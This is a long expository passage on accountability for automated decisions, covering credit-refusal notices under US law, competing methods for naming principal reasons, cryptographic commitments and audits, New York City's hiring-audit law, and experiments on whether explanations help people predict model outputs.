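Karlan and Kugelberg (2025) reject the general right in *No right to an explanation*, arguing that it is often unnecessary, unfeasible or poorly aimed, although explanations can be valuable in particular settings. The Australian case gives them some support, because the recipients needed someone to publish one bad rule, and individual rights to an explanation would have been a slow way to get it published. But the case also supports Vredenburgh's claim that people can defend themselves once they know the rule, and a right makes it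 less likely that they must wait for a campaign to reveal it.

### Justification as a judge would write it

Górski applies a similar idea to credit scoring and distinguishes justification more sharply from technical explanation. Philosophers of science separate the *context of discovery*, how someone reached a conclusion, from the *context of justification*, the reasons that support it. A judge may lean towards one party because of a hunch or a bad mood, but the parties expect the judgment to set out the facts, the law and an argument that connects them. For Górski, LIME and SHAP belong to the context of discovery, so a bank that passes their output on to a customer has answered a developer's question without justifying the decision to the customer.

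Górski extends the comparison to banks that buy their scores from an outside agency. A Polish court may consult an expert and usually follows the expert's opinion, but it cannot justify its judgment merely by saying that the expert has decided. Górski thinks a bank should likewise have to give more explanation than that the agency's score was low. A proper justification would set out the facts of the case and the legal and contractual provisions that apply, then show how the decision follows from them.

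In support, Górski cites experiments in which lawyers looked at passages of text that explanation methods had marked as most influential on a classifier. The lawyers were unsure how to interpret them. This is some evidence that technical output does not look like a reason, even to people who work with reasons professionally. However, the lawyers were not judging loans, and the experiments do not show that borrowers would find a legal argument more useful than the sentence "without the missed payment, you would have received the loan."

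Under this view, the lender could keep its full table private, but it would have to disclose the rules that decided this case and the evidence behind them. It would also have to explain why the threshold is 50 and not 45. Providing a readable model or an attribution does not require that explanation. Some lenders might be more reluctant to disclose this reason than their code, since it could be that 50 was the most profitable threshold.

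A greater danger is that the justification may not reflect the process that produced the decision. Suppose the 500 trees refuse the applicant because of the missed payment, and a clerk then writes a sound paragraph about the applicant's modest income. The letter gives a good reason for refusing the loan, but not the competitor's actual reason. If the applicant finds a better-paid job and applies again, the trees may refuse again. Górski suggests that language models could write justifications from the case file and the output of explanation methods, but warns that they may present false information as fact. Additional rules written by experts are meant to guard against this. Without such a check, the applicant could not tell whether a well-argued letter was true.

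### American credit notices

Under US credit law, lenders must give their actual reasons for refusing an applicant, but they do not have to defend those reasons. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in lending on grounds such as race, sex and age. It also introduced the *adverse action notice*, which must give a refused applicant the specific principal reasons for the decision. Under Regulation B, which implements the act, a lender may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

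The regulation comes with a sample form that lists 24 reasons, including "length of residence" and "income insufficient for amount of credit requested". Selbst and Barocas report that most lenders keep to the listed reasons because using the form properly protects them from liability. For the applicant with 35 points, the lender would probably tick "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others".

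According to the official commentary on Regulation B, the reasons must describe factors that the lender really considered or scored, and listing more than four is unlikely to help. The lender must disclose even a nonintuitive factor, but need not say how or why it counted against the applicant. For example, a lender that refuses credit because of the age of the applicant's car must disclose that factor, even though its connection with creditworthiness may not be clear to the applicant.

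Congress wanted the notices to teach people how to improve their chances. This works for a reason like "no credit file", which a borrower can do something about. It works badly when the rules are irregular. In 1980, the legal scholar Winnie Taylor described a scoring system then in use that gave these points for time at the current address:

| Time at address | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Less than 6 months | 39 |
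| 6 months to 1 year 5 months | 30 |
| 1½ years to 3 years 5 months | 27 |
| 7½ years | back to 39 |

Applicants who read "length of residence" on their notice would naturally conclude that they should stay where they were. If they had just moved in, staying would have lowered their scores for years.

Congress also hoped that lenders who had to give reasons would be less likely to discriminate. A lender that refuses people because of their race now has to lie about it, which is some deterrent. But a lender that relies on a stand-in for race, such as the applicant's neighbourhood, can truthfully give that as the reason. Applicants see only their own refusal, so they cannot tell whether the lender refuses one group more often than another.

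The notices may have had more effect on lenders' models than on applicants. Selbst and Barocas wrote in 2018 that credit models in use seemed fairly simple and relied mostly on inputs with an obvious link to default, such as past payments. They think the disclosure laws are the likely cause, but nobody can be sure, since lenders also had commercial reasons to keep models their staff understood.

### Two permitted methods, two top reasons

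The commentary lets a lender find the principal reasons by comparing the applicant either with all applicants, as in the Shapley calculation, or with those whose total was at or slightly above the passing score. Suppose the second group averages 35 points for income, 8 for address and −12 for missed payments. With the 20 starting points, their average total is 51.

| Item | The applicant | All applicants | Difference | Applicants who just passed | Difference |
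| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Monthly income | 24 | 30 | −6 | 35 | **−11** |
| Time at current address | 6 | 10 | −4 | 8 | −2 |
| Missed payments | −15 | −3 | **−12** | −12 | −3 |
| **Score, with 20 starting points** | **35** | **57** | **−22** | **51** | **−16** |

The applicant's main problem depends on the comparison group, even though the scorecard, the applicant and the decision stay the same. It is the missed payment if the comparison is with all applicants, but if it is with those who just passed, the main problem is income and the missed payment hardly matters.

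The reversal occurs because the applicant is compared with different groups of people. An average of −3 points means one missed payment for every five applicants, so the applicant's missed payment stands out. Those who only just passed have four missed payments for every five people. Many of them passed despite a missed payment because they earned more, 3,500 euros a month on average, so compared with them the applicant stands out for low income rather than for the missed payment.

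A lender that lists two reasons would name the missed payment and the income under either method, but in a different order. A lender that lists only one would send a different letter depending on the method. Both letters would be accurate and comply with the regulation, but the applicant would learn something different from each. An applicant who reads that income was the problem might work towards the 3,500 euros that successful applicants typically earn. With that income, the applicant would have 20 + 35 + 6 − 15 = 46 points, and the lender would refuse again. An applicant who reads about the missed payment learns which single change would have led to approval, but can no longer make it.

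The commentary also allows any other method that produces results substantially similar to those of either one. Since the two methods can give different main reasons, lenders have a good deal of choice, and they do not have to tell the applicant which method they used. A lender that does not want to discuss how harshly it treats missed payments could choose the comparison that makes them look unimportant.

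The idea of a principal reason becomes doubtful for applicants near the threshold. Taylor imagined a scorecard with eight factors and an applicant who falls one point short. A slightly better result on any factor would have changed the decision, so the lender could call each one a principal reason, and picking four would be arbitrary.

### Complex models and the current law

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which now administers Regulation B, applied these duties to complex models in two circulars. In May 2022, it warned lenders that they could not excuse missing or vague reasons by saying their model was too complicated to understand. In September 2023, it told them not to choose the closest reason on the sample form if it was not the real one. For instance, if a lender's model rejects an applicant because of their profession, "income insufficient for amount of credit requested"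 is probably not an adequate reason.

In May 2025 the bureau withdrew both circulars, along with dozens of other guidance documents. The act and the regulation still require lenders to give specific principal reasons, and neither has an exception for complex models. The competitor with the 500 trees therefore has the same duty as before, but lenders no longer have guidance on how the bureau would interpret it.

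The amendments to Regulation B that the bureau proposed in November 2025 concern other parts of the regulation, chiefly *disparate impact*, the doctrine that a lender can be liable for a neutral rule that harms a protected group more than others without a sufficient business reason. The doctrine matters for justification because a lender facing such a claim has to defend the rule itself, which the notice never requires. Selbst and Barocas noted in 2018 that the Supreme Court had not decided whether the credit act allows these claims, but that most appeals courts to consider the question had permitted them. If borrowers cannot bring them, US credit law will still require lenders to state their reasons, but borrowers will have fewer ways to make lenders justify those reasons.

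Colorado's 2024 act on high-risk AI would have extended the duty beyond credit to fields such as employment, housing, insurance and health care. When a system contributed to an adverse decision, the deployer would have had to tell the affected person the principal reasons, how far the system had contributed, and what data it had used. The person could also have corrected wrong data and appealed. Legislators postponed the act, and the state's newer law, SB 26-189, is due to take effect on 1 January 2027.

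### Do people give better reasons than machines?

The objections to reasons written after the fact apply to people as well. A loan officer who refuses an applicant at the end of a long day may sincerely cite a missed payment, even though the same application would have passed in the morning. In 2019 John Zerilli and colleagues argued on such grounds that critics hold algorithms to an unrealistic standard. They pointed out that human decision-making is also full of hidden influences, and that society accepts explanations of it in terms of what people believed and wanted to achieve. They would ask for the same kind of explanation for algorithmic decisions, rather than an account of the algorithms' internal architecture.

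Olsen and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from administrative law. The existing duty to give reasons has protected citizens from officials even though nobody could inspect the officials' minds, so they see no basis for a stricter duty when an official uses software. They propose an "administrative Turing test", named after Alan Turing's test of whether people can tell a machine's answers from a person's. An authority could use software to produce decisions only as long as a caseworker could not immediately tell them from colleagues' decisions. This would catch clumsy or irrelevant reasoning, but not a false reason in fluent official prose, which software can now produce in any quantity.

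Mario Günther and Atoosa Kasirzadeh replied to Zerilli and colleagues in 2022 that a double standard can be right. They describe two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet higher standards of transparency than people, and discuss what this means for automated transport and other fields. The self-driving car that failed to slow down for a cyclist shows why their view is plausible. A human driver may have no explanation beyond "I didn't see the bicycle." But the car's manufacturer has to find out which component failed, because every other car with the same software may fail in the same way.

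The same difference exists in lending, but it is milder. A bad rule in a scorecard affects every applicant, not just the few whom one tired loan officer would treat unfairly. A model's reasons are also easier to check than a person's. Vredenburgh argues that requirements for algorithms should be at least as strict as those for people, partly because technical methods have made explanations easy to produce.

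The two sides are closer than they seem, because they are partly addressing different questions. Zerilli and colleagues have a strong case about what counts as a good reason. A missed payment is as good or bad a reason for refusing a loan whether a person or a program relies on it. Their case is weaker on how much proof a deployer should offer that the reason it gives determined the decision. Before the competitor cites the missed payment, it can run the application through its trees again with that payment left out and see whether the decision changes, but nobody can run the same test on the loan officer.

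## The view that records and tests matter more than explanations

Rerunning an application with one input changed requires a saved copy of the model and the data, but no understanding of the model. Some philosophers and computer scientists want accountability to rest mainly on such checks. They ask the deployer to show that its system follows its stated rules and performs as well as claimed, which they think is often possible even when nobody understands how the model works internally. For the applicant with 35 points, an examiner would check that the lender applied the table it had adopted, that the data were right, and that people who score below 50 do default more often. The examiner could run the same checks on the competitor's 500 trees.

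### Aspirin before its explanation

In *Against Interpretability* (2020), the philosopher Maya Krishnan challenges the common belief that machine learning has an important "black box problem". Krishnan argues that "interpretability" has no precise meaning when people apply it to algorithms, so they can't tell whether a given technique provides it. People also usually want interpretability as a means to something else, such as justified decisions or freedom from discrimination. If they treat the lack of interpretability as the problem, they overlook other ways of achieving those goals. In Rotterdam, for example, the journalists found signs of discrimination by comparing inputs with scores, and interpreting the 500 trees would have been a less direct way to find them.

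Records and tests work well for detecting discrimination, which can be measured, but less well for justifying decisions. Repayment records can show that borrowers with a missed payment default more often, but someone still has to justify deducting 15 points for it.

Alex John London, another philosopher, drew a similar conclusion from medicine in 2019. Doctors prescribed aspirin for most of a century before anyone knew how it relieves pain, and researchers are still unsure why lithium steadies mood. Doctors trusted both drugs because there was evidence that they worked. But convincing explanations have often misled doctors. In the 1980s, they gave heart-attack patients drugs to suppress irregular heartbeats, because such heartbeats often precede sudden death. A randomised trial then found that the drugs made patients more likely to die. London would therefore judge a medical model by careful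 tests of its accuracy for a stated use, and would not reject it just because nobody can explain it.

A drug trial is a much stricter test than most models face. A test on old records could not expose the fault in the pneumonia model that rated asthma patients as low-risk. A trial in which a hospital used the model to decide whom to admit could have exposed it, but only by putting those patients in danger. People found the fault by reading the model, before anyone got hurt.

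Similarly, lenders know whether the people they approved repaid, but not whether the people they refused would have. To test its threshold the way researchers test a drug, the first lender would have to approve a few randomly chosen applicants with fewer than 50 points and see whether they repaid. If those with 35 to 49 points repaid as reliably as those with 50 to 64, the lender would be turning away good customers.

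Even a good trial covers only the conditions in which it took place. In *The Allure of Simplicity*, Grote calls London's kind of position *reliabilism* and treats it as one of three responses to opaque medical models, alongside explanation methods and models that are interpretable by design. Grote considers opacity a problem when it makes it harder to ensure that a model will work elsewhere, or for clinicians and machines to decide well together. Likewise, a loan model tested during an economic boom may fail in a recession, and someone who knows what the model relies on is more likely to foresee the failure.

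### Why publishing the code proves little

In *Accountable Algorithms* (2017), Kroll, Huey and colleagues worked out how deployers could prove facts about their systems to people who never see the model. They were responding to legal scholars who wanted deployers to publish their source code.

Even experts often miss what matters when they read code. Heartbleed, a flaw that endangered most internet users, came from a common programming mistake in code that anyone could read. Reviewers missed it, and it went unnoticed for two years. Code is even less informative when a model has learned its rules from data. The program that trained the 500 trees could be a few standard lines, and the trees would be in a separate file. Even if the competitor published everything, the applicant couldn't tell whether the published program was the one that had refused the loan.

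Testing avoids some of these problems but has limits. A black-box tester, who cannot see the scorecard's table, might send in invented applicants who have lived at their address for one, three and five years. Seeing two points for each year, the tester might conclude that 15 years would bring 30 points. A white-box tester, who can see the table, knows that the points stop at 20, after ten years, and would try nine, ten and eleven years. One test above ten years is enough because the lender treats everyone in that range alike. For the 500 trees, a white-box tester can pick applicants just above and just below each cut-off, while a black-box tester has to guess where the cut-offs are.

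Testing cannot settle every question about a program. A theorem from 1953 shows that no general method can decide, for every possible program, whether the program has a given interesting property. Kroll and colleagues conclude that engineers should design a system from the start so that they can prove the important facts about it. They call a fact that holds for every input an *invariant*. For the scorecard, one invariant is that an extra missed payment never raises the score. A proof of an invariant covers all applicants, including those no tester thought of. But it shows only that the program matches its specification, which may be unwise or illegal.

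### Sealing the scorecard

Kroll and colleagues most want deployers to prove *procedural regularity*, meaning that the deployer made each decision under rules it had fixed in advance and applied consistently. They do not require the rules to be public, because they accept that a tax office that published its warning signs of evasion would help evaders, and that lenders have trade secrets and private data to protect.

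Suppose the first lender's threshold had been 35 when the applicant applied. A manager who disliked the applicant raised it to 50 after seeing the file, then edited the log to show that it had always been 50. Logs are ordinary files, so this is easy to do. The lender could rule it out with a *cryptographic commitment*, the digital equivalent of a sealed envelope:

1. Before it takes any applications, the lender saves its table and threshold in a file and adds a long random number, the *opening key*.
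2. It runs the file and the key through a hash function, a public calculation that turns any file into a short string of characters. A changed threshold gives a completely different string, and finding a second file that gives the same string is impossible in practice.
3. It publishes the string, commitment A, somewhere that fixes the date, such as a newspaper. Nobody can work out the table from the string.
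4. When it decides on an application, it makes commitment B to the applicant's data and commitment C to the decision.
5. If a court later orders it to, the lender hands over the files and keys. The court repeats the calculation and checks that the strings match.

The random key matters most for B. Without it, an outsider could run every plausible combination of income, years and missed payments through the hash function until one produced the published string.

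The manager's trick now fails, because a file with the new threshold doesn't match A. But until a court intervenes, nobody knows whether A contains a scorecard or gibberish, or whether the lender still has the key. Kroll and colleagues suggest that a court could assume the worst about a file the lender can't open. They prefer to prevent this situation with a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else.

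The standard teaching example involves a colour-blind person with a red ball and a green ball that otherwise seem identical. A friend says that the colours differ. The colour-blind person hides the balls, swaps them or not, and shows them again, and the friend says whether they were swapped. If the balls had the same colour, the friend could only guess, and would get all 20 rounds right about once in a million attempts. After 20 correct answers, the colour-blind person can be confident that the colours differ, but still doesn't know which ball is red.

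The lender's statement is more complicated: "The rules in A, applied to the data in B, give the decision in C." Software translates the scoring and the comparison with the threshold into equations, and the lender proves that it knows numbers that satisfy them. It can send the proof with the refusal letter, and the applicant can check it by computer without learning the points or the threshold. If a neighbour's letter refers to the same A, the applicant and the neighbour both know that the lender judged them by the same rules. The method works for any program, so the competitor could use it for its 500 trees, though Kroll and colleagues warn that it can be inefficient for some uses. A lender could also prove, for instance, that a score would have been the same if the applicant's gender had been different.

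None of this shows that the rules are good or that the data are true. A scorecard that took off 15 points for being left-handed could still have a valid proof. If the missed payment belongs to someone else with the same name, the proof will still be valid. The lender could help by giving each applicant the opening key to B, so that they could see which data about them it had used.

Random choices need an extra safeguard. Each year the US State Department runs a lottery for 50,000 immigrant visas. Even if it published the program and the results, officials could have secretly rerun the draw until a friend won. Kroll and colleagues propose that the program calculate all its random choices from one starting number, the *seed*. The department could derive the seed from dice thrown in public and a number it had committed to beforehand. Anyone with the seed and the list of entrants could then repeat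 the draw. In one case of lottery fraud, a court convicted an employee of an association of US state lotteries who had installed software on the drawing computer and used it to buy winning tickets. A lender that approved random applicants to test its threshold would need the same safeguard, because its staff could otherwise approve loans to friends and claim they were part of the experiment.

### What an auditor needs for one refused loan

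An auditor who wants to check the refusal a year later needs the following.

| What the auditor needs | For this applicant | What it allows the auditor to check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Inputs | 2,400 euros, three years, one missed payment, with the source and date of each | Whether the lender had the right data |
| Model version | The table in force on that day | Whether the lender used the approved table |
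| Threshold | 50, with the date and the name of whoever set it | Whether anyone changed it for this case |
| Output | 35 points, refused | Whether the arithmetic and the decision agree |
| Human steps | Who opened the file, when, and what they changed | Whether a person really took part |
| Means to rerun the case | A working copy of the old software | Whether the same data still give the same result |

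A system can be traceable, auditable or testable without being all three. A lender that keeps perfect logs but shows them to nobody has a traceable system that isn't auditable. If the lender gives an auditor everything in the table but has never said what would count as a failure, the auditor has nothing to test the system against. A test needs a criterion that the system could fail to meet, such as "at most 5 percent of approved borrowers default within two years", rather than a claim like "the scorecard is responsible".

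A program logs only what its programmers told it to log. Kroll and colleagues add that deployers often send sensitive logs to a separate, restricted computer, because intruders commonly erase their traces. AI agents make the chain of records longer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026) proposes a "decision–action lineage" that runs from the source data through each inference and decision to its effects, with an entry every time one agent hands over to another. If a language model reads the applicant's income from bank statements, the log should include the statements, the figure the model extracted and the version of the model.

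The EU's AI Act, whose duties take effect in stages, makes part of this law for high-risk systems, including those that assess people's creditworthiness. Article 11 requires the provider to write technical documentation before the system goes on the market and to keep it up to date. The documentation covers how the provider developed the system, what data it used, how it tested the system, and the test results. Article 12 requires the system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime. The competitor's 500 trees would fall under these rules. The scorecard might not if people chose all its points by hand, because the Act's preamble excludes systems that only carry out rules written entirely by humans.

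Article 12 is less specific than the table above. It lists minimum contents only for systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric features, where the log must include the period of each use, the database searched and the people who verified the result. It doesn't require a credit system to log the score or the threshold. Other articles generally require companies to keep the logs for at least six months, so an applicant who complains after a year may have to rely on another law that required keeping them longer. The documentation is for authorities, while Articles 13 and 86 cover what deployers and affected people must be told.

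### How far inside the auditor gets

Stephen Casper and colleagues argued in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) that auditors need much more than the ability to give a model inputs and read its outputs. With white-box access, an auditor can also examine the model's internal numbers, search efficiently for inputs that make it fail, and retrain it to see how its behaviour changes. Grey-box access gives the auditor only some of the internals. The paper also describes "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, the documentation, and the developer's own test results.

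The level of access hardly matters for the scorecard, since a few invented applications can reveal the whole table, but it matters a lot for the 500 trees. A black-box auditor could send in thousands of applications and miss a branch that affects only people from one small town, while a white-box auditor could search the trees for every test that uses the town. Either auditor would need outside-the-box access to find out why the lender picked a threshold of 50, for example to the minutes of the meeting where the lender chose it.

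Companies worry that auditors will leak their models. Casper and colleagues answer that auditors can work on the company's premises or through a controlled interface, under legal duties of confidentiality. Under this view, a deployer needs to disclose only a little to the public but almost everything to an auditor, so the public has to trust that the auditor is competent and independent.

### A ratio of 0.75

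Auditors of hiring tools often use the *impact ratio*, which divides one group's selection rate by the rate of the group selected most often. Suppose a tool selects 200 of 500 men and 90 of 300 women:

men: 200 / 500 = 40%

women: 90 / 300 = 30%

impact ratio for women: 30% / 40% = 0.75

Under the *four-fifths rule*, a ratio below 0.8 is a sign of possible discrimination. The rule began in California and entered US federal guidelines in 1978, according to *Fairness and Explainability in Automatic Decision-Making Systems* (Kirat, Tambou and colleagues, 2022). It is a rule of thumb, and a low ratio doesn't prove discrimination. In the example, six more women would have brought the ratio to exactly 0.8.

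The result also depends on applicants whose sex the auditor doesn't know. In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) calculate how much these applicants could change it by assuming that all of them belong to one group, and that the tool selected either none or all of them. If 100 more applicants had not stated their sex, and all were women, the selection rate for women would be between 90 / 400 and 190 / 400, or 22.5 and 47.5 percent. Dividing by the men's 40 percent gives a ratio between 0.56 and 1.19. The assumption is extreme, but it shows that the 0.75 calculated without these applicants could be far from the true ratio.

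### New York City's audit law

New York City was the first place to require such audits of commercial hiring software. Local Law 144, which took effect in July 2023, forbids employers to use an *automated employment decision tool* unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias by race and sex within the past year. The employer must publish a summary of the audit and tell applicants that it uses the tool. Employers who violate the law face fines of 500 to 1,500 dollars a day.

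The law sets no minimum impact ratio, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.3 complies by publishing that number, though it may be liable under other laws. The employer also largely decides whether the law applies. A tool counts only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives the output more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule human conclusions. Two employers using identical software can have different duties. Most of the British employers the ICO spoke to described their tools as only supporting decisions. If New York's employers are similar, this is a large loophole.

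In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search employers' websites as a job seeker might, for up to 30 minutes each. *Null Compliance* (2024) reports that 18 of the 391 employers had published an audit and 13 had published a notice to applicants. Nobody can tell how many of the others broke the law, because an employer without an audit may not use such a tool, or may have decided that the law doesn't cover its tool. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". Of the 26 employers who answered their questions, 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

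The published results looked good, with only nine of the 386 impact ratios below 0.8. But auditors interviewed for a companion study said many tools on the market fall below that level, and some had clients who paid for an audit and then chose not to publish it. An employer's lawyer might well recommend not publishing, since a fine under the city's law could cost less than a discrimination suit based on the audit.

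Gerchick and colleagues later collected 116 audits, and 53 percent of them had at least one ratio below 0.8. This is more consistent with the earlier figure than it seems, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and a single low one is enough to count. In 83 percent of the audits, the race or sex of some applicants was missing. Some auditors used invented test data instead of real applicants, which the law allows when there isn't enough real data. Some of these auditors made up applicants' scores with a random number generator, so their audits didn't test the hiring tool.

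Even real data might come from other companies, since the law lets employers that use the same tool pool their results. For tools that give scores, auditors calculate how often each group scores above the median, but an employer might interview only the top tenth. Women could score above the median as often as men and still be rare in the top tenth.

*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024), by Cen and Alur, adds that the city's rules let auditors decide how they get access to the algorithm, what evidence they collect and how they interpret it. Most employers rent their tools, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor typically has direct access to the vendor's software and training data. As a result, many auditors only analyse a table of past results and never submit a test application, which makes their audits weaker than even black-box testing.

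The New York State Comptroller reviewed the city's enforcement of Local Law 144 in December 2025 and called it "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). RiskTemplate's *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the city agency in charge had found one violation among 32 companies, while the state's auditors found 17 potential ones. The Comptroller's announcement, reposted by 100 Percent Bronx (2025), says the agency had trouble spotting violations when employers neither disclosed their use of AI nor posted an audit. Timko and Schmidt, who work for a company that sells these audits, write in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the agency has agreed to adopt most of the recommendations. The city has a similar problem with its own software. In August 2026, City & State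 (2026) reported that another state audit found the city relies on its agencies to report which AI tools they use.

Local Law 144 is poor evidence against audits in general, because it lacks most of what Kroll or Casper and their colleagues ask for. But it shows how easily a legislature can require audits without requiring the access, pass mark or supervision that would make them informative. The law has had one clear benefit, because without the published figures Gerchick and colleagues couldn't have discovered how bad the audits were.

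### The applicant whose file is wrong

Good results across thousands of people provide very little information about any one of them. Suppose the first lender has 10,000 applicants a year, and the files of 100 of them contain a missed payment that belongs to someone else. The scorecard could predict defaults accurately, have an impact ratio of 0.95 and apply the same rules to every file, and those 100 people would still lose 15 points because of the error. The comparison with medicine also fails here. A doctor who prescribes a drug because of a trial watches how the patient responds and can stop the treatment, but an applicant whom the lender wrongly refuses gets no chance to show that they would have repaid.

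The objection is strong against statistical tests but weaker against records, which do concern individuals. If the applicant with 35 points never missed a payment, the log shows the false entry, and rerunning the case without it gives 50 points and the loan. Nobody has to explain or defend the 15 points. But someone has to look at the file, and an auditor who samples 200 of the 10,000 applications can expect to find about two of the 100 false entries. That may be enough to reveal a problem with the lender's data, but it doesn't get the other 98 people their loans.

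Kroll and colleagues agree that knowing the rule is no substitute for reviewing individual decisions. They add that if people checked only their own decisions, favours and unequal treatment of groups would go unnoticed. For example, if the manager approves a friend who has 35 points, the friend is unlikely to ask for an explanation.

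## Whether explanations help people predict what a system will do

A readable model or an explanation is of little use unless it helps people understand the system better, whereas an auditor can check records and run tests without understanding the model. Researchers usually test this understanding by asking people to predict the system's outputs. So far, people tend to predict better when shown a short formula or a small set of rules, but many explanations of opaque models have made no measurable difference.

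### Two tests and a score

Doshi-Velez and Kim described two kinds of test. In one, *forward simulation*, a person sees a new input and predicts the output. A lender could ask someone to predict its decision on an applicant with an income of 2,000 euros, five years at the same address and no missed payments. Anyone with the scorecard can work out that 20 + 20 + 10 = 50 points, which means approval.

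In *counterfactual simulation*, the person knows the output for one case and predicts how a change to the case would alter that output. For example, they might predict whether the applicant with 35 points would have got the loan with an income of 3,500 euros and five years at the address. The scorecard gives 20 + 35 + 10 − 15 = 50, which is enough. An applicant who knew only that an income of 3,900 euros would have been enough could not have worked this out. In some tests, people also predict the size of the change, as in a questionnaire in *Are Logistic Models Really Interpretable?* (2024).

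The usual score is a difference:

gain = accuracy with the explanation − accuracy without it

If people predict 12 of 20 decisions correctly without an explanation and 15 of 20 with one, their accuracy rises from 60 to 75 percent, a gain of 15 percentage points. Comparing the two scores matters because people can do well without learning anything. If a lender refuses 80 percent of applicants, someone who always predicts a refusal will be right 80 percent of the time.

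*Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) added three precautions. The test cases must differ from the explained ones, because a LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability and so reveals the answer. People must answer every question, or a method that covers only a few easy cases will look better than it is. The model must be wrong in half of the test cases, or people can score well by working out the right answer themselves and ignoring the model.

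### A visible formula for apartment prices

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four experiments with a total of 3,800 people. Participants estimated apartment prices with the help of a model that computed a weighted sum of either two inputs (bathrooms and floor area) or eight. Some participants saw the weights and others saw only the predictions. The two models predicted the same rounded prices for all but one unusual apartment, so differences between the groups had to come from how the model was presented.

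Participants guessed each prediction before seeing it. In the first experiment, with 1,250 people, those who saw the two-input formula guessed most accurately. Those who saw the eight-input formula did worst, on average even worse than people who saw no formula. The researchers had not planned to compare these last two groups, but the same pattern appeared in their second experiment, with 750 new people. This supports Lipton's warning that a weighted sum is not necessarily readable.

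Being able to predict the model did not lead people to use it better. People who saw the short formula did not follow the model more closely than those given an eight-input black box, although doing so would have improved their estimates.

The researchers invented an apartment with one bedroom and three bathrooms, which the model priced far too high because it added 350,000 dollars for each bathroom. Surprisingly, people who could see the model's weights corrected this mistake less than people who could not. But for a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, the researchers found no significant difference in how closely the two groups followed the model. In a later experiment, the difference between the two groups on unusual apartments essentially disappeared when a note pointed those apartments out.

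The weights had probably drawn people's attention away from the apartment itself. When participants had to estimate the price before seeing the model, those who could see its formula corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. This difference in attention also helps explain why reading a model worked so well in the pneumonia case. The people who noticed the asthma error were examining the model, while these participants were pricing one apartment after another, much as a loan officer works through a pile of applications.

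### Five explanation methods, two clear gains

Hase and Bansal tested explanations of neural networks on 32 students who had taken courses in computer science or statistics. One network classified film reviews as positive or negative, and another used tables of personal data to predict whether someone earned more than $50,000 a year. In the forward test, students studied 16 examples and predicted the network's outputs for new cases. They then studied the same examples with explanations and predicted the outputs for the same new cases again. In the counterfactual test, they predicted the output for an edited input, first without and then with an explanation of the original output.

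The table shows the gains in percentage points. It divides the same responses once by type of data and once by type of test. Only the two gains in bold were statistically significant.

| Method | What the student sees | Film reviews | Tables | Forward | Counterfactual |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| LIME | Weights for a few inputs | 1.0 | **11.3** | 5.7 | 5.3 |
| Anchor | A rule that almost guarantees the output | 1.7 | 5.0 | 0.9 | 5.7 |
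| Prototype | The most similar known case | 3.7 | 1.7 | −2.6 | **9.5** |
| Decision boundary | Step-by-step edits that flip the output | −1.9 | 5.3 | −0.9 | 2.5 |
| Composite | A combination of the other four | 3.8 | 0.3 | −2.1 | 7.4 |

Even the two clear gains are uncertain. The true benefit of LIME on tables could plausibly be anywhere from 2 to 20 points, and that of prototypes in counterfactual tests from 1 to 18. At the usual 5 percent threshold, 20 comparisons would produce one false positive on average even if no method worked. But the test had so few students that it could easily have missed real benefits.

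The prototype method also differs from the others in that it is itself a model. It classifies a case by comparing it with known cases, and it was nearly as accurate as the ordinary networks. Its success therefore supports building some readability into a model more than it supports explaining an opaque model afterwards.

An explanation of one decision may not help people predict another. In one example, a network had rated a review beginning "A bittersweet film" as positive, and Anchor gave the word "bittersweet" as a sufficient condition for that rating. The students had to predict whether the rating would change after an edit replaced "bittersweet" with "teary" and changed two other words. Anchor's rule didn't help them because it covered only reviews that contain "bittersweet".

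Students also rated how well each explanation showed "why the system thought what it did". The composite explanations were among the best rated but did not clearly improve students' predictions. For film reviews, a rating of 5 rather than 4 on the seven-point scale was associated with a change of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points in the chance of a correct prediction. A lender that asks applicants whether its letters are clear may therefore learn little about whether the applicants can predict its decisions.

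### Experiments with people in 2026

In *Rules or Weights?*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) gave 340 people explanations of neural networks that classified wines and mushrooms. Some got a small decision tree, others a list of weights, and a third group a mixture of both. Each explanation agreed with the network in 90 percent of the test cases.

When people could see the tree, they correctly predicted 78.7 percent of the outputs for mushrooms and 74.8 percent for wines, where guessing would give 50 percent. When the tree was hidden, both figures fell to 63.9 percent. Hiding the weights made no significant difference. People predicted 72.3 percent of the outputs for wines using the weights from memory, but only 65.6 percent for mushrooms with the weights in view. Which format works better depends on the data and on whether people can look at the explanation when they need it.

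Participants found it harder to do counterfactual tasks, in which they had to change one property of a wine so that the network would classify it differently. They succeeded in 43.6 percent of attempts with weights and 26.8 percent with the tree. A loan applicant who wants to know what would get them a loan next year faces this kind of task.

These figures probably overstate how much the explanations help, because the researchers excluded another 300 people who failed a comprehension check. Participants had also already studied the explanation before the trials that hid it, so those trials are not a true control. The drop from 78.7 to 63.9 percent shows how much people forget, but it doesn't show how well someone who had never seen the tree would do.

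Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, varied how accurate the explanation was. They showed 200 people curves with a region highlighted as the explanation and asked whether an AI would put each curve in class A or class B. The researchers had invented the AI and its rule that a peak in the right region meant A and a valley meant B, so they could shift the highlighting off target by an exact amount.

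| Overlap of the highlighting with the right region | Average share of correct predictions |
| --- | --- |
| 100% | 69.0% |
| 85% | 62.5% |
| 70% | 54.4% |
| 55% | 52.5% |

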